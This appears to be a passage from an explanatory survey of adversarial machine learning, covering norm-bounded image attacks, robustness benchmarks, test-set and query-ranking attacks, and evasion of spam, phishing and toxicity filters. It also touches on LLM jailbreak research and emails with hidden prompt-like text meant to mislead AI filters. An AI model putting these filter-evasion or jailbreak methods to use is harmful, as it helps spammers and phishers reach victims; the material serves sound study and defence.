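Later work studied attacks outside the norm limit. Jordan and colleagues combined pixel noise with small shifts, rotations and warps, and found that networks were robust only to the kinds of change they had trained on. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes two broader lines of research. Some researchers train a model against several known attacks together, usually with different norm limits, while others aim for robustness to attacks the defender has not foreseen. The paper studies how to adapt a model when a new kind of attack appears.

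Laidlaw and colleagues belong to the second group. They trained models against changes within an LPIPS limit instead of a pixel norm, and tested them on five other attacks: max-norm noise, 2-norm noise, warping, recolouring and changes to the image's JPEG compression. The table shows the percentage of pictures each model labelled correctly on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in a hundred categories. The fourth column counts only pictures the model labelled correctly under all five attacks, and the last column gives results for a stronger attack that searches within the LPIPS limit.

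| Training | Untouched pictures | Max-norm attack | All five attacks | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against max-norm changes | 81.7 | 55.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Against 2-norm changes | 75.3 | 46.1 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| Against LPIPS changes | 72.6 | 45.0 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

The second row shows much the same result as the MNIST experiment. A model that withstands the max-norm attack on more than half of the pictures withstands all five attacks on only one in two hundred of them. Training with LPIPS helps a great deal, although it uses none of the five attacks. But the resulting model mislabels more than a quarter of untouched pictures, and the stronger attack still defeats it almost every time. The method is also designed only for changes that people can't see. Laidlaw and colleagues note that visible patches may fall outside their limit, and so would a thick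 line or a scrambled background.

Gilmer and colleagues had anticipated another difficulty with this approach, which is that the best measures of similarity rely on deep networks, the very thing researchers want to test. As a more practical option, they suggested listing families of changes that preserve a picture's content, training on some of them and testing on the rest. This would not give a worst-case guarantee, but it would show how well a model handles changes it wasn't trained on.

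*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still define attacks by the norm limit. The latter, a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that the limit is "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity".

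## Reasons other than security for studying small perturbations

Gilmer and colleagues aimed their critique at papers that claimed a security benefit. They did not rule out another justification for studying small perturbations, and Goodfellow, one of the five co-authors, argued for it.

### A toy problem that outgrew its purpose

When Szegedy and colleagues first studied small perturbations, they gave no security motive for altering pictures. In 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy built on the finding by measuring a model's error rate within a fixed distance of the test pictures. They reasoned that a change below some size should never alter what a picture shows. If the original shows a cat, so does every picture within the limit, and researchers can test a model on an enormous number of pictures without labelling them by hand. This method covers only a tiny fraction of all possible pictures,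 and labelling the rest automatically is difficult.

According to Gilmer and colleagues, the 2014 paper presented a toy problem in the hope that it would be easy to evaluate and that its solution would generalise to other problems. Neither hope had come true by 2018. Evaluation was so hard that 18 defences had looked stronger than they were. The best solutions essentially trained the model on the score itself, and the gains did not seem to carry over to other attackers, as the MNIST experiment confirmed.

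Goodfellow replies in a footnote to the 2018 paper that work on small perturbations "supports a useful form of basic research" if it illuminates techniques, shortcomings or advances in deep networks, and that it may later matter for security. His co-authors partly agree. They suggest presenting defences against small perturbations as contributions to machine learning, since an error that an attacker finds by optimisation is still an error and worth removing if possible.

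In the forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a reader of the 2018 paper guesses at a less flattering reason for the topic's popularity. The problem fits in one short equation, requires no domain knowledge, and produces funny results. Convenience is still a good quality in a toy problem, as long as someone occasionally checks whether the solutions carry over to realistic problems.

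### Three motives

Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues listed three common reasons to evaluate a model's robustness. The familiar one is to stop an adversary who will attack the system, though they add that an attacker who alters road signs may have little financial motive.

Another reason is to measure how a system behaves in the worst case, which matters even if nobody is attacking it. Suppose a system fails once in a billion trials. An engineer who runs a million random trials has a probability of

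1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000

of seeing a failure, which is just under 0.1%. She would need about three billion trials for a 95% chance. A million trials therefore can't distinguish this system from one that never fails. An adversary looks for the failure instead of waiting for it, so if a powerful adversary finds nothing, there is strong evidence that chance won't cause a failure either. Gilmer and colleagues mention an extreme case from earlier work on an artificial dataset, where an adversary could reliably find errors even though the model's error rate on random test items was below 10⁻⁸.

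This argument is much weaker when the adversary succeeds. A successful search shows that a failure exists but not how often it occurs, and random noise usually disturbs a model less than a chosen perturbation does. A failed search also covers only the inputs the adversary was allowed to try. The designers of a self-driving car have to worry about fog, glare and signs that have blown over, all of which change some pixels by more than 8. The standard rules therefore test the worst case within a rather narrow range of conditions.

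The remaining reason is to measure progress towards human ability. Models are about as accurate as people on many image tasks, but an adversary can often reduce a model's accuracy to random guessing with changes that would hardly affect people. Carlini and colleagues think this suggests that people and machines make decisions in fundamentally different ways, so they treat robustness as a measure of progress separate from accuracy. The comparison is fair only if people can still recognise the altered images.

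Carlini and colleagues say the motive should determine the evaluation method, but they want a threat model even for work unrelated to security.

### Is the toy problem a necessary first step?

A researcher who cares only about security might still want to solve the toy problem of small perturbations first, reasoning that a model that fails on small changes will fail on larger ones too. Carlini and colleagues accept that norm-bounded robustness does not imply robustness in more realistic settings, but they think it is "almost certainly the case" that a model that lacks it will not be robust in those settings either. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, likewise describe the norm-bounded condition as necessary but not sufficient, and cite Gilmer and colleagues for this. Gilmer and colleagues did not make that claim. They concluded that without certainty about the attacker's constraints,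 increasing robustness "has no clear relationship to security".

Whether the claim holds depends on which inputs the attacker can submit. Let B(x) be the set of inputs within the norm limit of a starting input x, and let A be the attacker's action space. If A contains all of B(x), the attacker can submit any input in B(x) that the model gets wrong, so a model that is robust on A must also be robust on B(x). Banned pictures fit this condition well, because someone who uploads a digital file can set every pixel value, and a change of at most 8 leaves the victim recognisable. If the filter misses such an altered copy, a working attack exists, although a harasser with only a few queries may not find it.

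The argument can fail when the attacker can't produce the altered input. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers usually let the attacker change the model's input features directly, and that these features can be hard to reverse-engineer in malware detection and language modelling. Suppose a toy malware detector records whether a program encrypts the user's files and whether it deletes the originals, and raises an alarm if both are true. Ransomware that does both triggers the alarm. Changing one "yes" to "no" in the record prevents the alarm, and this is the smallest possible change under the 0-norm, so the detector has no robustness to small changes on this program. But a program that matches the altered record no longer does what the ransomware's author needs, so no working ransomware of this kind evades the detector if its records are accurate. This example is a best case for the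 defender, because real detectors rely on cruder signs that an author can often hide.

The standard score may also count errors that don't help the attacker. Defenders against malware may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, but if a small change makes the detector flag a harmless program, the score drops just as much.

The necessary-condition argument also doesn't help in choosing between two imperfect models. In Laidlaw and colleagues' ImageNet-100 results, the model with max-norm training did better than the one with 2-norm training against the max-norm attack, but far worse against all five attacks together. A defender who faced all five and chose by the max-norm score would have picked the worse model.

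### Where the scores stand

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 186 defended models from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests defences with AutoAttack. The 98 CIFAR-10 models in the category with a max-norm limit of 8 date from 2018 to 2024. The most robust of them labels 75.28% of pictures correctly under attack and 93.6% of untouched pictures. The table gives averages for all four categories, and its last column compares defended models with ordinary models of exactly the same design, where Bunzel found a published figure for one. CIFAR-100 is a collection of tiny photographs in a hundred classes.

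| Pictures | Limit on the change | Models | Correct on untouched pictures (%) | Correct under attack (%) | Accuracy lost on untouched pictures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | max-norm, 8 of 255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2-norm, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | max-norm, 8 of 255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet | max-norm, 4 of 255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | 8.52 |

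The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier misclassifies 0.5% of unperturbed images, while the most robust model misclassifies 6.4%, nearly thirteen times as many.

Whether that price is worth paying depends on how many inputs come from attackers. Let p be that share, and suppose the ordinary model gets every attacked picture wrong. The two models are equally accurate overall when

99.5(1 − p) = 93.6(1 − p) + 75.28p,

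which gives a p of about 7%. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow had made a similar comparison for an earlier defence and found a break-even point of 7.1%. Goodfellow uses it in the 2018 paper to argue that researchers should estimate real conditions, because it is usually too optimistic to assume that attackers never appear and too pessimistic to assume that they always do. These attackers would also have to stay within the norm limit, though.

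Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, investigated why such a simple problem remained unsolved. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial pictures, which they had generated at seven levels of quality. They then fitted a formula to the results:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

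L is the loss, here a mixture of the losses on untouched and attacked pictures. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. A, B, α and β are fitted constants, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. In the full version, B and E also depend on the quality of the artificial pictures.

The fit helped them use their computing power more efficiently. Their best network reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, 3 points above the previous record, after training on 300 million artificial pictures. But the formula predicts a ceiling of about 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end AI chips. Their largest training run used a little over 10²¹, so the estimate is a long extrapolation and the exact figure is unreliable.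 It is still good evidence that larger versions of the same method won't solve the problem soon.

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked people to classify attacked pictures that had fooled their best network. From this small study they estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of the attacked pictures. In one example, people no longer agreed that the picture showed a horse. Human performance on this test is therefore near 90%, which puts the best network about 15 points behind people instead of 25. A model that scored 100% would have to give some pictures a label that people reject, so a perfect score is neither necessary for security nor desirable. They want researchers to change the attack so that it produces only pictures that still match their labels.

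The result also bears on Carlini and colleagues' third motive, because some of the errors look more like human errors than they did in 2019. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work by Elsayed and colleagues, in which attacks on ordinary networks fooled people only when they had little time to look. Gaziv and colleagues found that people were easier to fool when the attacked network had been trained for robustness. At least some of the changes that still fool a robust network seem to change what people see as well. This finding about vision is useful even if no attacker ever uses such a picture. The 90% figure for people is not a worst case, however, because the attack searched for changes that would fool the network. A search aimed at people might fool them more often.

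### Two reasons to write a paper

In their position paper on attacks against large language models, "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress" (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026; first circulated in 2025 under a different title), Rando and colleagues propose at least two valid reasons for research on attacks: studying real vulnerabilities and advancing scientific understanding. They want each paper to state its reason and reviewers to judge it accordingly. A demonstration against a deployed system can be valuable when the harm is clear and immediate, even if nobody can define "harmful" precisely. A scientific paper should choose a formal, well-defined problem, such as norm-bounded perturbations, on which researchers can measure progress and compare methods.

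Gilmer and colleagues had given similar advice in 2018, when they asked researchers either to study a realistic attacker or to give a specific reason, probably unrelated to security, for studying small changes. Bartoldson and colleagues' paper shows why this choice matters. Its contribution to security is a 3-point gain against an attacker nobody has encountered, but it also contributes to science by offering an explanation of why the scores stall and exposing a fault in the test.

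Rando and colleagues also argue that if researchers can't make progress on well-defined problems, there is little hope for the vaguer problems of language model security. This is plausible if the toy problem is an easier version of the real one, but sometimes it isn't. The operator of a real service can limit queries and close accounts, while the standard rules usually give the attacker the whole model and unlimited attempts. Some of the remaining errors on CIFAR-10 also come from pictures whose labels are wrong after the attack, and no defence could or should remove those errors.

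One of four alternative views that Rando and colleagues discuss is that the field is finally working on the right problem. On this view, norm-bounded changes were a useful stand-in, and researchers could have invented similar limits for language models, such as allowing only jailbreaks that use a prefix of fixed length. They mostly chose to study real, unbounded attackers instead, which is close to what Gilmer and colleagues had asked for. If so, the problems may look harder only because researchers have stopped simplifying them.

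Others think jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than image errors. An image classifier must answer "guacamole" for guacamole but never for a cat, whereas a developer may want a language model never to give instructions for explosives, whatever the user types. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms and a user can split a harmful request into harmless questions.

A third group argues that it may be enough to make failure unlikely by surrounding the model with other defences and keeping some details secret. Rando and colleagues agree that this has protected users but worry that it stops outsiders from testing the system rigorously.

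Finally, many people believe the field is already making progress because newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may generally be true, but they distinguish average-case vulnerability from worst-case security, which they think has barely improved. Most models still produce harmful output under attack, and rare successful attacks will matter more as models become more capable. A falling average success rate can't settle this disagreement, just as a million random trials can't rule out a one-in-a-billion failure.

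## The starting input, given or chosen

Under the standard rules, the attacker receives a random picture and has to make the model fail on it. Robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a model still labels correctly under attack, assumes this too. If robust accuracy is 70%, the attack fails on 70 of every 100 pictures, but an attacker who can choose the starting picture can use one of the other 30. That freedom helps a spammer who wants any advertisement to get through, but not one who needs to send a particular message. Choosing the picture may help an attacker more than being allowed to make a larger change.

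### The test-set attack

Gilmer and colleagues illustrate this with the test-set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs, like those in the test set, and hopes that the model mislabels one. A change of size zero lies within every norm limit, so the standard rules allow it. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable, because each had a non-zero error rate on its test set. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had similarly observed in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, the easiest attack needs no change in 20% of cases.

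Against an accurate model, one such attempt will probably fail. But suppose the model gets a share p of the attacker's inputs wrong, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table compares an attacker who submits unmodified inputs to a model with a 1% error rate and one who perturbs pictures to fool a defended model that has 70% robust accuracy. The second attacker tries a new starting picture whenever the perturbation fails.

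| Starting inputs tried | Untouched inputs, 1% error rate | Perturbed inputs, 70% robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30% |
| 3 | 3% | 66% |
| 10 | 10% | 97% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% |

To keep the first attacker's chance of success below 5% over 100 attempts, the defender would need an error rate of about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. A white-box attacker doesn't need repeated attempts on the real system, because he can test pictures on his own copy of the model and submit only one that works. Even if the model had a robust accuracy of 99%, he would have 100 usable starting pictures in a test set of 10,000.

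The independence assumption often fails. Suppose a model mislabels 10% of night photographs and no daytime ones, and a tenth of all photographs are night scenes, so its overall error rate is 1%. An attacker who draws at random from both kinds has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. But if each attacker has photographs of only one kind, the tenth who have night scenes will almost certainly succeed and the others never will, so the average chance is only 10%. Attempts with near-copies of one picture, such as successive frames of a video, aren't independent either. Resubmitting an identical picture to a fixed classifier doesn't help, although repeating a request can help against a language model that picks its replies partly at random. The defender can also end the attempts early by closing the attacker's account.

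The p in the formula must also be the error rate on inputs that would serve the attacker. If a filter misses 20% of banned pictures and makes no other mistakes, and one upload in 1,000 is banned, its overall error rate is 0.02%. But an attacker with five different banned pictures has a 67% chance of getting at least one through.

### Not Hotdog

Gilmer and colleagues found people carrying out something like the test-set attack on Not Hotdog, a popular smartphone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. They searched Twitter for posts tagged #NotHotDog and collected cases in which users had fooled the app. Some of the pictures showed ordinary objects, such as a granola bar and a traffic cone, while others were staged, such as one of a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

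These attackers presumably had no special expertise in machine learning. They didn't need to know the app's design or training data, and they made no attempt at subtlety. Gilmer and colleagues count the unstaged pictures as test-set attacks and regard the staged ones as similar in kind to the model's other errors. People tend to post their successes, so we can't estimate from the tweets how often such attempts work. The tweets do show that untrained people can find errors in an app that is reasonably accurate on natural pictures.

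### Ordinary errors and security

Many of the defences in the 2018 survey increased the error rate on untouched pictures, which made the defended models more vulnerable to the test-set attack than an undefended model. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that researchers should assume a higher test error makes a system less secure, and that anyone who proposes such a defence should explain why the extra errors are tolerable in the application. They add that some errors are worse than others. For example, losing an important email to the spam folder is worse than letting one spam message through.

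They also cite a mathematical result for one artificial, high-dimensional dataset. On that dataset, a model with some ordinary error must also be sensitive to small changes, so the only way to improve its robustness under the 2-norm is to reduce its ordinary error significantly. Nobody had shown such a tight link for photographs.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors in a separate subsection of the same paper. He argued that a standard test set may not resemble the conditions of real use, and that the volume of inputs a model gets wrong usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find them. He also asked whether the errors are repeatable and whether other models share them, since shared errors let an attacker develop the attack on a substitute model.

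His example is the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the full permitted amount, in a single step, in whichever direction raises the loss. It produces one altered picture for each original. Together these pictures take up zero volume in the space of all pictures, yet an undefended model will very probably mislabel any one of them. An attacker can exploit such predictable errors with little effort.

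In Bunzel's CIFAR-10 figures, which model is safer depends on what the attacker can do. Someone who submits ten random unmodified pictures has about a 5% chance of fooling the best ordinary model at least once, since it mislabels 0.5% of such pictures, and a 48% chance of fooling the most robust one, which mislabels 6.4%. An attacker who can make norm-bounded changes does better against the ordinary model. If it fails on every attacked picture, he succeeds with the first, whereas against the robust model he has a 25% chance with the first picture and a 94% chance within ten.

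So a less accurate model can be safer against a particular attacker, and Gilmer and colleagues' general rule is too strong. The rule is still a sensible default when the likely attackers are people with a phone and some spare time. The comparison that produced the 7.1% break-even point also included a third model. It was more accurate on ordinary pictures than the defended model and more robust than the undefended one, but it was not the best choice at any share of attackers.

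### Ranking starting inputs by ease

The table applies to an attacker who picks starting pictures blindly, but some pictures are much easier to attack than others. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, began with 19,025 ImageNet pictures that seven different models all labelled correctly. They added random noise or changed the contrast, without searching for a harmful change, and kept every pixel within 38 of its original value on a scale of 0 to 255. About half of the pictures (9,615) were then mislabelled by at least one model. When altered, these fragile pictures also fooled other models far more often than the rest did.

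Ozbulak and colleagues worried that the choice of starting pictures could skew benchmarks. Two researchers who each draw 1,000 at random could find that the same attacks transfer between models at rates up to 12.5% apart. The team published a list of the fragile pictures so that others could avoid these extremes. An attacker would instead want to start with the fragile ones.

Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, measured how many queries an attacker can save this way. Their attacker has a large pool of starting images and wants to succeed on several of them. He can query the target model, which returns its probability for each label, and he has local models trained for the same task.

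He first attacks every picture on the local models. He puts the pictures that fool the most local models at the top of the list, and breaks ties by how few steps the attack needed. He then submits each altered picture to the target once, in that order. If he still needs more successes, he ranks the failures by

l(x, y) = max(log f(x)_y − max_{i≠y} log f(x)_i, 0),

where f(x)_i is the target's probability for label i and y is the true label. A small value means that the true label is barely ahead of its nearest rival. The attacker starts with the smallest values and spends up to several thousand queries on each picture, using the answers to improve the perturbation.

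The table gives the average number of queries. In the random-order column, the attacker keeps trying each picture until he succeeds or reaches the query limit. The last column gives the number he would need if he knew in advance which pictures took the fewest queries.

| Target model and pool | Successes wanted | Random order | Ranked | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, 1,000 pictures | 10 | 24,054 | 20.4 | 10 |
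| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, 1,000 pictures | 100 | 251,917 | 826 | 108 |
| ImageNet, undefended, 100 pictures | 1 | 15,046 | 28 | 1 |
| ImageNet, undefended, 100 pictures | 10 | 285,855 | 78,844 | 34,949 |

On CIFAR-10, submitting each altered picture once in random order produced ten successes after about 101 queries, so most of the drop from 24,054 came from trying every picture once before using thousands of queries on any of them. Ranking the pictures cut the number of queries by another factor of five.

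Ranking doesn't always help. When Suya and colleagues removed the local models and ranked unmodified ImageNet pictures by the target's probabilities, the first success took an average of 32,490 queries, more than the 22,178 needed in random order. They suspect that ImageNet models fit natural pictures too closely for those probabilities to predict how many queries an attack will need. The same method worked well on CIFAR-10, where ten successes took 1,070 queries instead of 25,005.

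A defender's limit of 100 queries would not have stopped the attacker who needed 20, even if the average successful attack takes thousands. But that attacker had useful local models, and he received full probabilities, which many services would not return.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could choose the whole picture. The defender submits a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". The attacker gets the model's code and parameters, and breaks the defence by finding one picture that unambiguously shows a bird or a bicycle but that the model confidently mislabels.

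In the contest announced in Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, attackers could submit arbitrary images and were not limited to slightly modified test images. The organizers dropped the norm limit because a defence against small pixel changes may still fail when someone rotates the picture slightly, and because they wanted models that never make confident mistakes, whatever the cause. Under the 2018 classification, these attackers are content-constrained despite the contest's name, since the picture has to show a bird or a bicycle.

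This freedom creates a labelling problem. A picture altered within a norm limit keeps the original's label, but a picture made from scratch has no original to take a label from. The organisers planned to show each submission to at least three people and reject it unless all of them were certain that it showed one of the two objects and not the other. The object had to fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, and drawings, toys and sculptures did not count. Defenders could appeal to a review board if they thought a picture was ambiguous.

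A model could also avoid mistakes by always abstaining, so the rules allowed it to abstain on at most 20% of a private set of clean pictures and required it to label all the others correctly. It also had to withstand every attack that earlier contestants had submitted. The first eligible defence to survive 90 days would win half of the prize pool, and the other half was for attackers.

Before the main contest, defenders had to pass a warm-up against three fixed attacks, two that altered pixels and one that rotated and shifted the picture. Brown and colleagues warned that a defence could pass for uninteresting reasons. They wrote one that stopped both pixel attacks by adding random noise to the picture and reporting only the winning label, which removed information the attacks relied on. A determined attacker could adapt to this defence, so Brown and colleagues wanted a contest with people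 on both sides.

The contest itself may never have started. According to the project's description, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, the warm-up is still under way and the contest will begin once somebody has conclusively solved it. Two undefended networks on the scoreboard labelled at least 98.8% of clean pictures correctly, but neither labelled more than 8% correctly on the two hardest tests.

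### The 2021 ImageNet contest

A later contest did run to the end, but its organisers chose the starting pictures themselves. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, describe selecting 15,000 pictures that the target models labelled correctly, which ruled out the test-set attack. Contestants could make large, visible changes to these pictures as long as the meaning stayed the same, so the task was content-preserving.

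In the first two stages, the score was the success rate multiplied by two measures of image quality. One measured how natural the submitted pictures looked as a set. The other was LPIPS, the perceptual distance that Laidlaw and colleagues used. Chen and colleagues say they added LPIPS mainly to stop contestants from submitting ready-made pictures from the internet, which could achieve a high success rate but would be "meaningless in this competition". The LPIPS part of the score fell to zero at a distance of 0.7, so a contestant who replaced the originals with unrelated pictures would score zero.

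In the final stage, five people judged whether each altered picture kept its meaning and five rated its quality. About a hundred teams made 3,007 submissions. The winning team used max-norm perturbations, trying limits from 4 to 64 and stopping at the smallest that seemed likely to fool the target. The runners-up had the lowest success rate of the top five teams in both earlier stages, but most of their pictures looked good. The organisers scored closeness to a given original, which rewarded contestants for staying close to the standard rules. A real attacker who already had pictures that fool the model would have no reason to do that.

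## Spam and phishing messages written from scratch

Unlike the 2021 ImageNet contestants, who had to stay close to someone else's picture, a spammer writes a message from scratch and can write a different one if the filter blocks it. Under the 2018 classification, this attack is content-constrained because the message has to sell something, which a blank email would not do even though it would probably get past most filters. The attack is often called unconstrained because it has no starting input and no limit on distance.

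An attacker has more freedom when any advertisement will do than when he must deliver one particular message, a distinction that Marco Barreno and colleagues had drawn in earlier work on spam. A seller of half-price tablets can reword his offer until one version gets through, even if the filter blocks 99 wordings in every 100. Someone who forges a letter from a candidate on the eve of an election needs readers to see that letter, so he can only disguise it, which makes his attack content-preserving.

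### Adding harmless words

The simplest statistical filter gives every word a weight and adds the weights up:

score = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

The filter gives a word a positive weight if it was more common in spam than in ordinary mail in the training data, and a negative weight if it was less common. Suppose the filter blocks any message that scores 3.0 or more, and the tablet offer scores 4.0. Words such as "meeting", "attached" and "Thursday" have a weight of −0.4 each. If the spammer adds these three words at the bottom of the offer, its score falls to 2.8 and the filter lets it through.

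| Harmless words added | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | blocked |
| 1 | 3.6 | blocked |
| 2 | 3.2 | blocked |
| 3 | 2.8 | delivered |

The spammer needs to add more than (4.0 − 3.0) / 0.4 = 2.5 words, so three are enough. The recipient still sees the whole offer, with three stray words underneath. If the spammer doesn't know which words help, he can add three hundred, because no rule limits the size of the change.

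The defender could shrink the weight of harmless words from −0.4 to −0.1. The spammer would then need to add eleven of them, which is still easy, but the filter would block more honest messages. For example, a pharmacist's note to a customer might contain drug names worth 3.5 and four harmless words. It would score 1.9 under the old weights and 3.1 under the new ones, so only the new filter would block it. If the filter had no negative weights, adding words could never lower a message's score, but ordinary words would no longer help honest messages get through.

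In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek tested whether spammers could get past two common types of filter by adding words typical of legitimate email. An attacker with no feedback from the filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer to each message. An attacker who could send test messages and see which were blocked needed only 30 words.

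### Misspellings and pictures of text

The spammer can also lower the score by removing words that raise it. If "tablets" has a weight of 1.5 and the filter has no weight for "t4blets", the misspelling lowers the offer's score from 4.0 to 2.5.

In 2006, D. Sculley, Gabriel Wachman and Carla Brodley built a spam filter to catch deliberately misspelt words, using a method biologists had developed for comparing genes that mutate. The filter looked at short strings of characters instead of whole words and let them match inexactly. "Tablets" contains the four-letter strings "tabl", "able", "blet" and "lets", while "t4blets" contains "t4bl", "4ble", "blet" and "lets", so two of the four match. If the filter also accepts any character in one position, "t?bl" and "?ble" match as well, and the misspelt word counts as much towards a spam verdict as the correct one.

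This defence assumes that the spammer changes only a few characters, which is a limit in the 0-norm. Gilmer and colleagues nevertheless exempt it from their criticism because the assumption has a realistic justification. The limit comes from the payload, since a customer has to recognise the word and can read "t4blets" but not "x4q9ets". The spammer may still change every word slightly, add harmless text or rewrite the offer, because nobody compares the message with a clean original.

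In 2023, Google's Gmail team replaced the part of its spam filter that turns text into numbers with one trained to cope with typing errors and look-alike characters. The team reported a 38% higher spam detection rate and 19.4% fewer false alarms.

In the 2000s many spammers put the offer in an attached picture instead of text, which left filters that read only text with nothing to score. When filters began to recognise letters in pictures, spammers speckled the background and tilted the lines of text. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce an example published by Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli because it shows how little the idea of a perturbation helps here. The spammer drew the entire image, so there is no original from which to measure a distance. Like text spam, image spam is content-constrained. The spammer can make the picture as ugly as he likes as long as people can still read the offer.

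### Hidden text and AI filters

An email's code can contain text that the mail program never displays. Cisco's Talos group reported in January 2025 that senders had used such hidden text more often in the second half of 2024. Some put invisible characters between the letters of a brand's name, so that a filter searching for the name failed to find it. In one English-language phishing email, hidden French words led Microsoft's filter to classify the message as French.

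A spam message with hidden text looks the same to its recipient as a clean copy, as it would with an indistinguishable perturbation, but the sender doesn't need the text to be invisible. If filters learned to ignore hidden text, he could go back to visible harmless words, which are less tidy but which his customers would tolerate. Filters can't block every message that contains hidden text, because legitimate newsletters use it for the preview line shown in an inbox.

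In September 2025, Microsoft described a phishing campaign that used a related trick. The attachment encoded its malicious instructions as a long series of business terms, and Microsoft suspected that a language model had written the code. Microsoft's filter still stopped the campaign, partly by using signs outside the text, such as a sender's address identical to the recipient's and a link to a site with a bad record. Attackers can rewrite text in seconds, but they need a new domain or sending account to change signs like these.

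Some senders now write messages to mislead filters that use language models. In August 2025 a malware analyst published an example, a fake Gmail password warning with hidden text that resembled a prompt and was apparently meant to draw an AI tool into long, useless reasoning. This email was still meant to be misclassified, unlike emails with hidden instructions for an AI assistant to obey.

In *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) studied phishing messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months. Employees had spotted and reported all of them, so the collection leaves out messages that fooled both the software and the reader.

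### Insults and altered sentences

Websites use similar filters on comments. In 2017 Hossein Hosseini and colleagues found that misspelling an insult, or putting dots between its letters, sharply lowered the toxicity score that Google's Perspective tool gave a comment. In *All You Need Is "Love"* (2018), Tommi Gröndahl and colleagues rebuilt seven published hate-speech detectors and found all of them brittle when attacked with typing errors, missing spaces and added harmless words. Adding "love" to a hateful comment is a good-word attack. Detectors that read characters held up better than those that read whole words, which fits the reasoning behind the 2006 spam filter. Training on attacked comments didn't remove the problem.

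The class depends on the author's aim, as it does with spam. Someone who wants to publish a specific slur against a specific person has to preserve that content, while someone who wants to post anything hateful has only a content constraint. Neither has to look like a polite commenter, because the target is meant to understand the insult, although a human moderator may remove the comment later.

Researchers usually set stricter rules for laboratory attacks on text. These attacks replace words in a given sentence with synonyms, and the result is supposed to keep its meaning and read naturally. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, the 2020 paper with the altered Shakespeare line, checked whether two leading attacks of this kind followed their own rules. The attacks often changed the meaning, and 38% of the altered texts contained new grammatical errors. The researchers then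 asked people how similar the words and sentences had to be to preserve the meaning, and tightened the attacks to match, which lowered the success rate by more than 70 percentage points.

So an attacker who must keep a sentence's meaning and grammar has a much harder task than the published success rates suggested. This doesn't much help the operator of a comment section, whose abusers don't care about grammar, but it is more relevant to phishing, where a clumsy sentence can make the victim distrust the message.

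### Pages that must also convince a victim

A phishing page imitates the login page of a bank or web service to steal visitors' passwords. The attacker usually writes it from scratch or starts from a copy of the real page. The page has to collect the password and send it to the attacker, and it has to look real to the victim. In the notation of the pharmacy example, it must lie in both C and N. It also has to get past the detector, but that alone doesn't steal any passwords.

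The arithmetic of harmless words applies to pages too. Google's older phishing filter, which ran inside the Chrome and Firefox browsers, combined 2,130 rules about a page's address, links and wording. Each rule had a weight and counted only if all of its features were present. The filter added the weights of those rules to get x, then computed

score = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

and flagged the page if the score reached 0.5, which happens when x is at least 0. If a page has x = 1.0, its score is 0.73. Adding code that triggers three rules with weights of −0.4 brings x to −0.2 and the score to 0.45, and the filter lets the page through.

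Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, automated this. Their program repeatedly deleted and added pieces of a known phishing page's code, without changing how the page looked or worked, until the filter's score was low enough. It succeeded on every page, in less than a second on average, even when it could see only the score. Limiting queries would have been difficult because the filter ran on users' own computers. Up to 81.25% of the altered pages also fooled a commercial Bitdefender detector that the attack had never queried. *Raze to the Ground* (2023) also attacks detectors by changing a page's code, using a search designed to need few queries.

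Lei and colleagues also proposed a defence that compares the structure of a new page with that of recently detected phishing pages. It caught all 915 altered pages in their test, but the attacker in that test made each one by altering a known phishing page. If a phisher builds a page from scratch, the defence has no parent page to compare it with.

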